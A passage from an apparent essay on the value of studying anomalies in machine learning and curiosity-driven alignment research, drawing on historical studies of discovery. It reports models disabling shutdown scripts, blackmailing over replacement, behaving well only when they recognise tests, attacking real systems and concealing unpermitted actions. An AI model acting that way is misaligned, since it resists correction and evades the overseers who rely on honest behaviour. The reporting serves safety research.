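Traditional statistics predicts that a model with too many parameters will fit the noise in its training data and do badly on new data. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* showed that this isn't always true of several kinds of modern network. As a network grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak at the size where the network can barely fit the training data, and then falls again. More data can also hurt, because a larger training set moves the peak towards larger networks. For translation models of a certain size, training on 4.5 times as much data made test performance worse.

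The same peak appears in ordinary linear regression. Suppose there are n training examples and p parameters, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the labels contain random errors with a variance of 1. When several solutions fit perfectly, the regression picks the one with the smallest parameters. The errors in the labels then add this much to the average squared test error:

p / (n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1

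n / (p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1

With 100 training examples, the formulas give:

| Parameters | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Near 100 parameters, only one solution fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, and it usually needs very large parameters. With 1,000 parameters, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest parameters spreads the effect of the wrong labels thinly across them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* generalises this point. A very flexible model can do well as long as something biases it towards simple solutions, and neural networks are only one example.

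The peak is also easy to remove, because a penalty on large parameters rules out the extreme solutions that cause it. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that for certain linear models with the best penalty, performance never gets worse as the model or the dataset grows. They also found that tuning the penalty reduced the effect in neural networks. OpenAI had already noted that the effect appears when developers use neither regularisation nor early stopping (ending training once performance on held-out data stops improving). It had also noted that the peak is small and easy to miss unless researchers add wrong labels. Since developers normally use some form of regularisation, double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

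Double descent excited some alignment researchers at first. In December 2019 Evan Hubinger argued in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* and *Inductive biases stick around* that the second descent shows how strongly training favours simple solutions. Among networks that fit their data perfectly, larger ones generalise better, so in some sense they must have found simpler solutions. Hubinger worried about mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, possibly not the one their developers intended. A general search procedure is a compact way to solve many problems, so a preference for simplicity might favour it. One reader called double descent perhaps the most striking fundamental discovery in machine learning in 20 years.

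Commenters raised two main objections. The first was that early stopping removes the effect, so it is weak evidence about realistic training. This only partly answers Hubinger, because training could favour simple solutions without producing a peak. The second objection is stronger. "Simple" can mean smooth, so that small changes in the input have small effects, or it can mean that a short program could describe the solution. The argument about mesa-optimisers depends on the second meaning, but training may favour only the first. Double descent can't show which kind of simplicity training favours, and the argument gave safety researchers a reason to worry but no way to detect the problem.

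Interpretability researchers found a modest use for double descent. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) extended the toy models of superposition, which had been studied with unlimited training data, to networks that overfit.

Some recent research on double descent is closer to practical problems. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. These models train on n pictures, each with m different patterns of noise, where m is often in the thousands. In simple models, test error peaks at around n × m parameters, far more than any practical model has, rather than at around n. But it starts to rise much earlier, at around n. After the peak it falls but stays above its earlier minimum, because the largest models move towards reproducing their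 training pictures.

Memorised pictures are a problem for anyone whose photographs are in the training data, but other researchers had already found that early stopping and weight decay reduce memorisation. Urfin and colleagues explain why large models need them, and show that a large model with the right amount of regularisation does better than an unregularised model of any size.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

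In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent abilities", which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. For safety researchers, this meant that a dangerous ability might appear in a larger model without any sign of it in smaller ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

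| Accuracy per token | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole answers | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy per token can improve steadily while accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then shoots up. Test size matters too, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers, the sudden jumps in performance became gradual improvements. In a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

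Wei replied that for many tasks the harsh metric is the right one, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The same is true of some dangerous abilities. A program that breaks into a server has to work from start to finish, so the threat can appear suddenly when a model that got most of the steps right starts getting all of them right. Du and colleagues gave a different reply in 2024. They compared models by training loss rather than size, and found tasks on which performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with metrics that change smoothly.

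Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a graph need not reflect a jump inside the model, but they did not show that all jumps are artefacts. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly. The dispute still produced useful advice for safety testing, which is to track a measure that gives partial credit alongside the one that matters in practice. A developer who does this may see an ability coming, but still has to decide how much partial progress would be dangerous.

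### Tokens that models had hardly ever seen

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the vectors that GPT models use to represent tokens, and found that some strange tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", lay close to the average of all the vectors. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other such tokens led to evasions or insults.

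The cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the model's vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Before training a language model, developers build its vocabulary by giving common strings of characters their own tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the name of a Reddit user who posted frequently in a counting forum, so it was common enough to get a token. The training text apparently contained hardly any of those posts, so the token's vector stayed close to its random starting value and the model never learned how to use it.

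In 2024, Land and Bartolo published an automated search for such tokens based on this explanation. It compares each token's vector with those of tokens known never to have occurred in training, then prompts the model to repeat the most suspicious ones. They found undertrained tokens in many different models. Developers can use the search to clean up a vocabulary before an expensive training run, or to block inputs that could trigger unpredictable output.

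That is a real engineering use, and it came just over a year after the first report. It matters little for safety because the explanation was so specific. The chatbot's bizarre insults came from a fault in data preparation rather than from something general about how language models go wrong, and correcting that fault does not help with the other tokens in the vocabulary.

### A model that seemed to resist being shut down

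Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. The models were solving mathematics problems in a simulated terminal, using a command to request each new problem. Partway through, they received a message that their next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown script so that it could carry on, sometimes after being instructed to allow the shutdown.

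Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a brief follow-up by the company's interpretability team, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team did not look inside the model. It read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, formed a hypothesis and changed the prompt to test it. Each version ran 1,000 times:

| Version | Model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
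| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance warning, and shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look more resistant than it was, because the team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. In many of the other runs, the model tried to submit its answers early or save them. The 84% figure is more informative. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

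A model's written reasoning can be misleading, so the effects of changing the prompt are better evidence. If the model had wanted to survive for its own sake, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist more, and it should also have resisted after finishing the task. The new instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, although the team had not used those models to develop the instructions. DeepMind concluded that the original test gives little evidence of a survival drive, though it shows that unclear instructions could cause accidents.

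Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. When Palisade clarified the instructions itself, resistance fell but did not disappear, and DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's prompts worked less well than its own. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's clarification. Confusion may therefore explain Gemini's behaviour but not every model's.

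A negative answer is useful when it changes what people do next. DeepMind's explanation took very little work and correctly predicted how new instructions would affect two OpenAI models. It also gives designers of such tests a control, since they can remove the conflict between instructions and see whether the resistance remains. Without this finding, researchers could have spent months looking inside models for a survival drive that this test gave them no reason to expect.

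Some readers thought the explanation missed the point. One commenter argued that the worrying part is the reasoning itself, because a model with almost any goal can work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving that goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An explicit instruction can override this conclusion today, but developers cannot list every harmful action that might help a model complete a task, and further training on long tasks may strengthen the tendency. One of the investigators replied that a model pursuing a task it has just received is much less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own, and that developers still have control if a sentence in the prompt can reliably make the model prioritise allowing shutdown.

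They agreed about the data but disagreed about how far such instructions can be trusted in future models. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement because it tested only one kind of conflict. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) treats shutdown resistance as part of a broader pattern that includes blackmail by models facing replacement and models protecting other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive to do so. Conflicting instructions could not explain the cases that had none, so each of those cases needs its own investigation.

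### Differences from the successes

Part of the difference between anomalies that led to useful work and those that led to little is whether they occur in models people use. Adversarial examples and attention sinks appear after ordinary training, while regularisation usually removes double descent. There are exceptions, since glitch tokens occurred in widely used models and led to little, while emergent misalignment led to useful work even though the insecure-code dataset behind it was artificial.

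It seems to matter more whether the explanation applies beyond the original oddity. The work on emergent misalignment suggested that fine-tuning can change a model's whole character, which led to inoculation prompting and to tests with very different data, whereas the explanation of glitch tokens applies only to glitch tokens. An explanation also has to be usable at the right time. Knowing that a winning ticket existed doesn't help someone choose the weights before training, and nobody could use Nanda's progress measures to predict a jump before knowing the frequencies involved.

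These differences are much easier to see in hindsight. In 2019, a method for training networks at a fifth of their size probably looked more promising than a study of why image classifiers detect patterns that people can't see. The comparison also covers only a handful of cases, and a different set might suggest other differences.

The failures in this section are unusual because so many people worked on them and wrote about them. More often, a researcher probably spends a week on an odd result, finds a bug or loses interest, and never mentions it again. Betley's insecure-code experiment came from a backlog of failed ideas, and several oddities were dropped from Szegedy's paper on adversarial examples. There is no public record of what happened to most of these ideas and oddities. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers publish negative results and keep shared catalogues of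 phenomena, with code that others can run. Without such records, nobody can say what share of investigated anomalies lead to nothing.

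## Studies of how discoveries were made in other sciences

Alignment is too young a field for anyone to know how often studying an anomaly is useful. Other sciences have longer histories, and since the 1960s people have tried to measure where useful discoveries in those sciences came from, often to settle arguments about research budgets. Most of these studies examined how much useful inventions depended on research that had no practical aim at the time, which is closely related to the question about anomalies, though the studies did not count anomalies themselves.

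### Weapons traced back to their origins

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes the US Defense Department's 1960s study of what it was getting for its research money. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. In each one they looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used, then traced it through documents and interviews to the people who had the idea.

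The teams counted "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They described 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many. About 91% were technological, such as developing a new material or device. The other 9%, or about 64 events, were scientific, and in 98% of those the scientists were mainly responding to a practical need. One or two of the 710 events therefore came from research done purely to extend knowledge.

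The count was fairly repeatable. Two teams separately studied the same torpedo, and although one investigated almost 40% more events than the other, its set included about 90% of the events in the smaller set. The two sets were also very similar in who had paid for the work and who had done it.

Science usually helped by explaining something engineers already used but didn't fully understand. For example, noisy propellers led to research on cavitation (the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water), which helped engineers design quieter torpedoes. Similarly, engineers ran into the problem of attention sinks before researchers explained it in detail.

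The Hindsight report acknowledges that the teams studied only successes and gave every event the same weight. The transistor, one of the scientific advances, therefore counted no more than any other event. If one scientific event were worth 100 ordinary ones, science's share would rise from 9% to 20% (163 out of 809). The report also warns against using its figures to judge the long-term value of basic research. Engineers used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations far more often than any recent discovery, but the teams did not count those laws and equations because the older weapons had depended on them too.

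### The same question with a longer memory

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in the United States, sponsored *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study charts the main research events behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a method of studying short-lived molecules). About 70% of the events came from "non-mission" research, which had no practical goal.

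| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 military systems | 5 major innovations |
| How far back | Mostly to 1945 | As far as the 1850s |
| What counted as an event | A new idea that the previous system had not used | A major step in research or development that led to the innovation |
| Share from research with no practical aim | About 0.2% | About 70% |

Much of the difference comes from the length of the period each study covered. In TRACES, non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The Navy introduced Polaris in 1960, so a discovery made 25 years earlier would date from 1935, a decade before Hindsight's main period began. The Hindsight teams also found that scientific research aimed at a specific problem took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

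Differences in how the studies defined an event widened the gap. Hindsight counted only what distinguished a new system from its predecessor, which excluded all the knowledge they shared. Sherwin and Isenson report in their 1967 summary, *Project Hindsight*, that only 10% of the innovations behind a system's improvement had been made by the time the earlier system was designed. The method was bound to favour recent work, so this figure is weak evidence of that work's value. TRACES had the opposite bias because it followed entire histories, and almost any invention's history leads back to basic science if followed far enough. The ferrite history, for instance, begins with research on the chemistry of crystals.

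Each study's findings suited its sponsor. Hindsight credited the Defense Department's own programmes with more than 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and TRACES supported the case for the kind of research the National Science Foundation pays for. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight. TRACES does look weaker, because five famous innovations are a small and selective sample. But Hindsight could not have detected most of the slow benefits that TRACES described, so it does not refute them.

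Because of survivorship bias, neither study can show what share of undirected research leads to something useful. Failures would also have been difficult to count, because a failed project can contribute to later ones. The Navaho missile never entered service, but the Hindsight teams traced guidance systems, onboard computers and rocket engines in later weapons back to it.

### Advances in heart and lung medicine

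Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the backward method to medicine in a 1976 paper in *Science*. They asked doctors to choose the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, and settled on ten. With the help of specialists, they picked 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. Of these articles, 41% reported research that had no clinical aim at the time. Comroe and Dripps classified 62% of the 529 as basic research.

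The 41% is a better estimate of how much research with no medical purpose contributed to medicine than the larger figure, which people often quote in support of curiosity-driven research. The larger figure counts all basic research, which Comroe and Dripps defined as research into how something works, whatever the reason for doing it. Any study of how blood vessels contract would count, including one done to treat high blood pressure. Even if all the research without a clinical aim was basic, at least 21% of the articles described basic research with a clinical aim.

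That estimate depends heavily on judgement. The specialists knew which advances had succeeded when they decided which older articles had been essential, and another group might have chosen differently. Richard Smith criticised the method in the *British Medical Journal* in 1987. Researchers in Britain later tried a more objective approach, using citations to trace the research behind advances in the care of newborn babies. They classified only 2% to 21% of that research as basic, and concluded that the original study was not repeatable.

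The lower figures are also biased, because doctors seldom cite the original source of textbook knowledge. Tracing citations therefore tends to miss the oldest and most general discoveries, which shortens the period covered, much as Hindsight's starting date did.

### Grants decided partly by luck

A more convincing way to measure the value of research is to compare similar fields that received different amounts of money. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for fields funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research.

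They used a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists score applications in their own specialty, and the NIH ranks the applications within each committee by score. Its institutes, which mostly specialise in particular diseases, then fund the best-ranked applications until their money runs out. Suppose two proposals are equally good, but one ranks in the top 10% because its committee received weak applications, and the other ranks only in the top 20% because its committee received strong ones. If the institute can afford to fund the top 15%, it will fund the first and reject the second. Some research areas therefore get extra money for reasons that have little to do with how promising they are.

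The researchers then compared how many patents drug and biotechnology companies obtained that were linked to each area. They traced links from grants to scientific articles to patents, without assuming that research on a disease would lead to treatments only for that disease. About half of the resulting patents were for other diseases, and a study that counted only the intended benefits would have missed them.

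In the working paper by Azoulay and colleagues, an extra $10 million of public money leads to a net increase of 2.3 private patents. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of the same project, gives 3.1 patents in the research area that receives the money, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

This is the best evidence of counterfactual value in any of these studies, because it estimates what would have happened without the extra money. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the NIH exists to improve health and all the areas compared had already attracted applications that experts thought worth ranking. A patent may also never lead to a useful treatment.

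*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (Azoulay, Li and Sampat, 2017) compared basic and applied grants and found no significant difference in how often they helped to generate patents. This result gives no reason to prefer or avoid basic research on practical grounds.

### Accidents in the middle of a search

Defenders of undirected research often point to famous accidental discoveries. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2018) gathered 118 examples, mainly from the archive of Robert Merton, a sociologist who had collected stories of unexpected discoveries for decades. Yaqub sorted them by whether the researchers were working on a particular problem and what the discovery turned out to solve.

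| Type | Was there a target? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | Yes | The original problem, by an unexpected route | After ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, Goodyear accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Pfizer tested Viagra for angina and found that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| Bushian | No | An existing problem | Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and discovered saccharin |
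| Stephanian | No | A problem that arose later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for safety glass |

Half of the types come from targeted research, so a lucky accident is not necessarily an argument for untargeted research. Yaqub also shows that the classification depends on the period examined. Someone who saw only Goodyear's rubber touch the stove might think the discovery was aimless luck, but he had been looking for exactly that result for the previous ten years.

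The examples cannot show how common each type is. Yaqub required only that the stories be plausible, and Merton had been unable to confirm many of them. People also tend to make a discovery sound luckier than it was when they retell it.

Some of the alignment cases fit the scheme quite well. Xiao's group wanted chatbots to use less memory and managed it through attention sinks, which they had not expected, so that case is roughly Mertonian. Betley's team found emergent misalignment while studying whether models can describe their own habits, which is closer to the Walpolian type. Even grokking was discovered during a project with a definite question.

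In all three cases the researchers had a target, but they were free to stop and investigate something else. Yaqub similarly concludes that public funders with a practical mission should define it broadly. He also warns that a drive for efficiency can remove the small irregularities that lead to discoveries. The biologist Salvador Luria recommended somewhat untidy experiments, as long as the scientist knows what was untidy and can trace a surprise back to it. The forgotten training runs that revealed grokking met that condition, because it was easy to see that they had only run for longer.

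### How much applies to alignment

The delays in these studies are the hardest part to apply to AI alignment. Suppose benefits arrive at random, with the same chance each year and a median wait of nine years, which was the median for Hindsight's directed science. Only about 21% would arrive within three years, or about 10% if the median were 20 years. If AI systems that could cause a catastrophe are only a few years away, most of the benefits would come too late to affect how people build them.

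Alignment research has moved much faster than that. Inoculation prompting appeared in the same year as the first paper on emergent misalignment, and the fix for the repeated-words problem came about two years after attention sinks got their name. Shorter delays are plausible because a new training method needs no factory or clinical trial. But we can only measure the delay for payoffs that have already arrived. Szegedy discovered adversarial examples in 2011, so any payoff that takes 20 years is still to come. A survey of alignment's successes today would therefore miss the slowest payoffs, as Hindsight did.

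This matters more for judging the research's eventual value than for deciding what to fund. A funder who thinks there are five years left should care mainly about payoffs within five years, so a short window is appropriate. Someone who expects the problem to last for decades should give more weight to TRACES.

The other difference is that Newton's laws applied to every missile in Hindsight, whereas a finding about one language model may not hold for the next, as happened with massive activations. Developers replace these models every few months. Still, a finding can outlast the system it came from, as findings from the work on Navaho and on induction heads did.

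The method used by Azoulay and colleagues could transfer to alignment research better than any of the percentages. Alignment funders also rank applications and reject some that are nearly as good as the ones they accept. They could keep those rankings and later compare what became of the projects just above and just below the funding cutoff, counting uses that nobody had planned. There are far fewer alignment grants than medical ones, so a single funder's results would be noisy, and several funders would probably have to combine their records.

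## Arguments for and against curiosity-driven alignment research

People in alignment lack records of what became of funded and rejected projects, so they have mostly had to rely on argument to decide how much research should be driven by curiosity. The argument became more public in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems for their importance to safety and checks its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal about future ones. Curiosity-driven researchers instead start from something puzzling and follow whatever seems most likely to explain it.

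Almost everyone in this debate supports more than one kind of research, but they disagree about the proportions. Both sides can cite the same recent success in their favour.

### A perfect score

In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it thought it was being tested, so the tests were measuring test awareness rather than alignment.

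Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic found a way round this. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, describes the method in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" with its activations on a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user". The difference is a vector that roughly represents test awareness, and they subtracted it while the model ran:

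h′ = h − c × (activations for the test prompt − activations for the real-user prompt)

where h is the model's usual activation vector and c sets the strength of the change. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

Nanda considers this a good argument for directed research. An important audit had stopped working, and interpretability researchers repaired it with a simple vector, one of the most basic methods they had. The repair didn't require decades of reverse engineering, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector. Nobody could have done the work much earlier, because older models rarely detected that they were being tested.

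But the case also supports curiosity-driven research. Anthropic wanted a score of 0%, and a team that cared only about the score could have stopped there. Lindsey's team also works in a more exploratory way than DeepMind's. According to the DeepMind post, members of Lindsey's team take an interesting question or behaviour and try many methods until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the final result but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind researchers consider the team unusually successful at exploratory work.

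The question came from a safety audit and was answered by people who like puzzles, so the case is a poor guide to how a whole field should divide its time. It is also unclear how much difference the research made, since researchers had predicted for years that models might recognise tests, and a careful auditor would probably have distrusted a perfect score anyway.

The 8% figure could be too low, because steering only partly removed the test awareness. It could also be too high, because the vector may contain other concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it.

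### Breakthroughs without a plan

The most ambitious case for curiosity is in the top comment on the DeepMind post, apparently by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Its premise is that nobody could have written a plan of impact for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. Ngo also thinks that asking which work will have the most impact within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. If alignment needs one, a field that always asks this question is unlikely to make one.

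The first premise is plausible, but it doesn't show how often curiosity leads to breakthroughs, which is what a researcher choosing a project needs to know. Even if every great discovery came from curious people with no plan, nearly all such people might discover nothing important, so this is survivorship bias again. Researchers with no plan for impact can also still have a clear target. Newton wanted to explain how the planets move, and could tell whether an explanation worked.

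The more important question is whether alignment needs a breakthrough. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risk from AI substantially. Nanda expressed a similar view in July 2025, when he told Rob Wiblin that no single method will guarantee alignment, so developers will have to layer several imperfect safeguards. Project Hindsight's 710 small advances fit Shah's claim about progress, though the study would have missed most slow, fundamental contributions.

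Ngo then clarified that deep understanding may not be necessary for survival, and put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Ngo worries that incremental work can easily backfire, so relying on it means relying on luck. To Ngo, only interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) seem reliably beneficial.

Shah found this combination of views odd and gave an argument based on the logistic curve. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is

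p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x adds up everything that helps or hurts. Raising x by 0.1 increases p by about 2.5 percentage points when p is 50%, but by only 0.2 points when p is 2%. Anyone who thinks the outcome is still uncertain should therefore expect ordinary improvements to matter.

This works only if researchers can tell which projects are improvements, but they don't have to be very good at it. Suppose 55 of 100 projects raise x by 0.1 and the other 45 lower it by 0.1. Together they raise p from 50% to 73%, even though any one of them might well do harm. If the split is 50 to 50, p stays the same. Shah thinks the total effect of incremental work is clearly positive, while Ngo is unsure whether much of it helps or harms. Neither offers data that would settle this, and the same doubt applies to curiosity-driven work, whose uses are harder to foresee.

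### Galileo and the glassmakers

David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, answered the DeepMind post in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), an essay based on a short conference talk. He compares pragmatic interpretability to spectacle-making in Venice around 1600. Spectacles were very useful, and the same craft soon led to the spyglass. In 1609 Galileo improved the spyglass's magnification from about three times to twenty, then showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still fifty miles away. The senators saw the military value and doubled his salary.

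Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky instead of using it to spot ships. He saw the moons of Jupiter, and his observations changed how people understood the Earth's place in the universe. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because it gives us a second example of intelligence, one we can take apart.

A reader called Davi objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time for years and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, replied that some questions are more important than others, and added more about Copernicus to the essay.

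The concession brings Bau closer to the DeepMind team, which also wants curious people to start somewhere promising. They would still choose different questions. Galileo chose his question because it was fundamental, while the DeepMind researchers want questions linked to safety. Bau lists three purposes for interpretability: catching deceptive models, helping people understand a world full of AI, and learning what thinking is. Bau thinks the second is the most important, but wrote the essay to defend the third.

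The essay is therefore a better argument for studying AI as a science than for expecting that study to make AI safer. Scientific discoveries can be of little practical use, as Galileo's were to spectacle makers. Someone could accept the whole essay and still think a safety funder should pay for something else.

### How much curiosity the field already has

The DeepMind team accepts that basic science may have "heavier tails", meaning that a few undirected projects could be worth far more than any planned one. It thinks some of the field should work this way, though its members disagree about how much. But it argues that one more researcher would do more good on directed work, because many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work most and so probably do more of it than its value justifies.

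This argument can hold even if basic science is at least as valuable on average as work on urgent problems. If a field has 90 people exploring and 10 working on urgent problems, adding an eleventh person to the urgent problems may help more than adding a ninety-first explorer, even if all the field's past successes came from exploration.

Its weak point is the lack of evidence about how many researchers favour basic science. The team's impression is that most interpretability researchers do, but it gives no figures and says it finds it hard to tell whether full reverse engineering is overcrowded. Nanda thinks interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, but that growth does not show how they choose their projects.

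An argument of this kind also weakens as people act on it. The DeepMind team wrote its advice in 2025, and by the end of 2026 Anthropic's closely watched interpretability team had moved in the same direction, so the balance is now different for the next researcher.

The DeepMind researchers also think that a near-complete account of a large model is still far out of reach. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), citing progress in finding simpler circuits that match a network's real computation more rigorously. A full account would be especially useful when two explanations of a model's behaviour, such as honesty and a convincing imitation of it, predict the same actions.

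In October 2026 Cammarata gave a more optimistic estimate of how hard full understanding would be. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

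If these results hold up, they weaken but don't remove an important reason for giving up on full understanding. Researchers who know what each neuron responds to must still work out what the billions of connections between neurons will do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Curiosity as a cause of the problem

Another commenter on the DeepMind post agreed that curiosity leads to important discoveries but saw this as a reason for caution. Curiosity was arguably the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years. Encouraging more people to follow their interests could therefore speed up development of the technology that worries them, even if they work in safety.

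Ngo replied that early AI researchers really were trying to understand thought. On this view, deep learning took off when the field put that goal aside and competed on scores that were easy to measure. Ngo admitted that such a story is easy to fit to the past.

Both accounts are probably partly right, and neither is much about alignment research in particular. The research on attention sinks is better evidence that the danger is real, since its largest benefits so far have been faster and cheaper models. However, Xiao's group began with an engineering goal, and other people's curiosity about the mechanism later helped with a security problem. Choosing projects for their practical value would not have avoided the side effect. Asking before publication who is most likely to use a result would help more.

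### Useful tools that explain little

Some critics think pragmatic interpretability will crowd out understanding. They argue that research can succeed either by explaining a model or by improving a measured result. Researchers on a pragmatic project have to do the extra work of looking inside the model, then compete on the measured result with simpler methods that skip this work. Projects that explain something but get worse results than those methods will tend to end, so eventually only work that scores well will remain in the field.

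They point to natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

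That training does not directly reward the text for being true. The first copy can describe thoughts that the activations do not contain, and nobody can trace a phrase in the description back to a particular part of the vector. An auditor may therefore read that a model suspected it was being tested when it did not.

The tool has still been useful. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark that required AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents with the alternatives, and could succeed without the model's training data. In the earlier auditing game, searching the training data had rivalled sparse autoencoders, which cast doubt on their value.

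The example shows that a tool can help with audits while explaining little about how a model works, but it doesn't show that such tools replace efforts to explain models. The DeepMind team answers that a measured task can itself test understanding. For instance, researchers can use their explanation to predict the result of a new experiment and then run it. Varma and colleagues did this when they predicted that further training on too little data would cause ungrokking.

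That answers the objection in principle, but researchers still have an incentive to beat rival methods, because a better score is easier to publish and to defend to a manager than a successful prediction about a puzzle. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, takes a middle position. It credits the pragmatic side with grounding research in real behaviour and data but argues that each side misses something important.

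### Anthropic's reasons for changing course

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new demands on the team than with a failure of curiosity-driven research.

People can no longer rely as much on reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking without writing it out, developers will need monitors that read their activations.

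Another argument is that AI systems have begun to cause real incidents. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Researchers need to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

The team also found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text was going well. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on such translations, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

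This supports strict planning less than it first appears to, because the team still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Investigating an incident also means explaining unexpected behaviour, much as curious researchers did with adversarial examples and grokking. The main difference is that the behaviour now comes from a deployed model and someone is waiting for the explanation.

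### What the disagreement depends on

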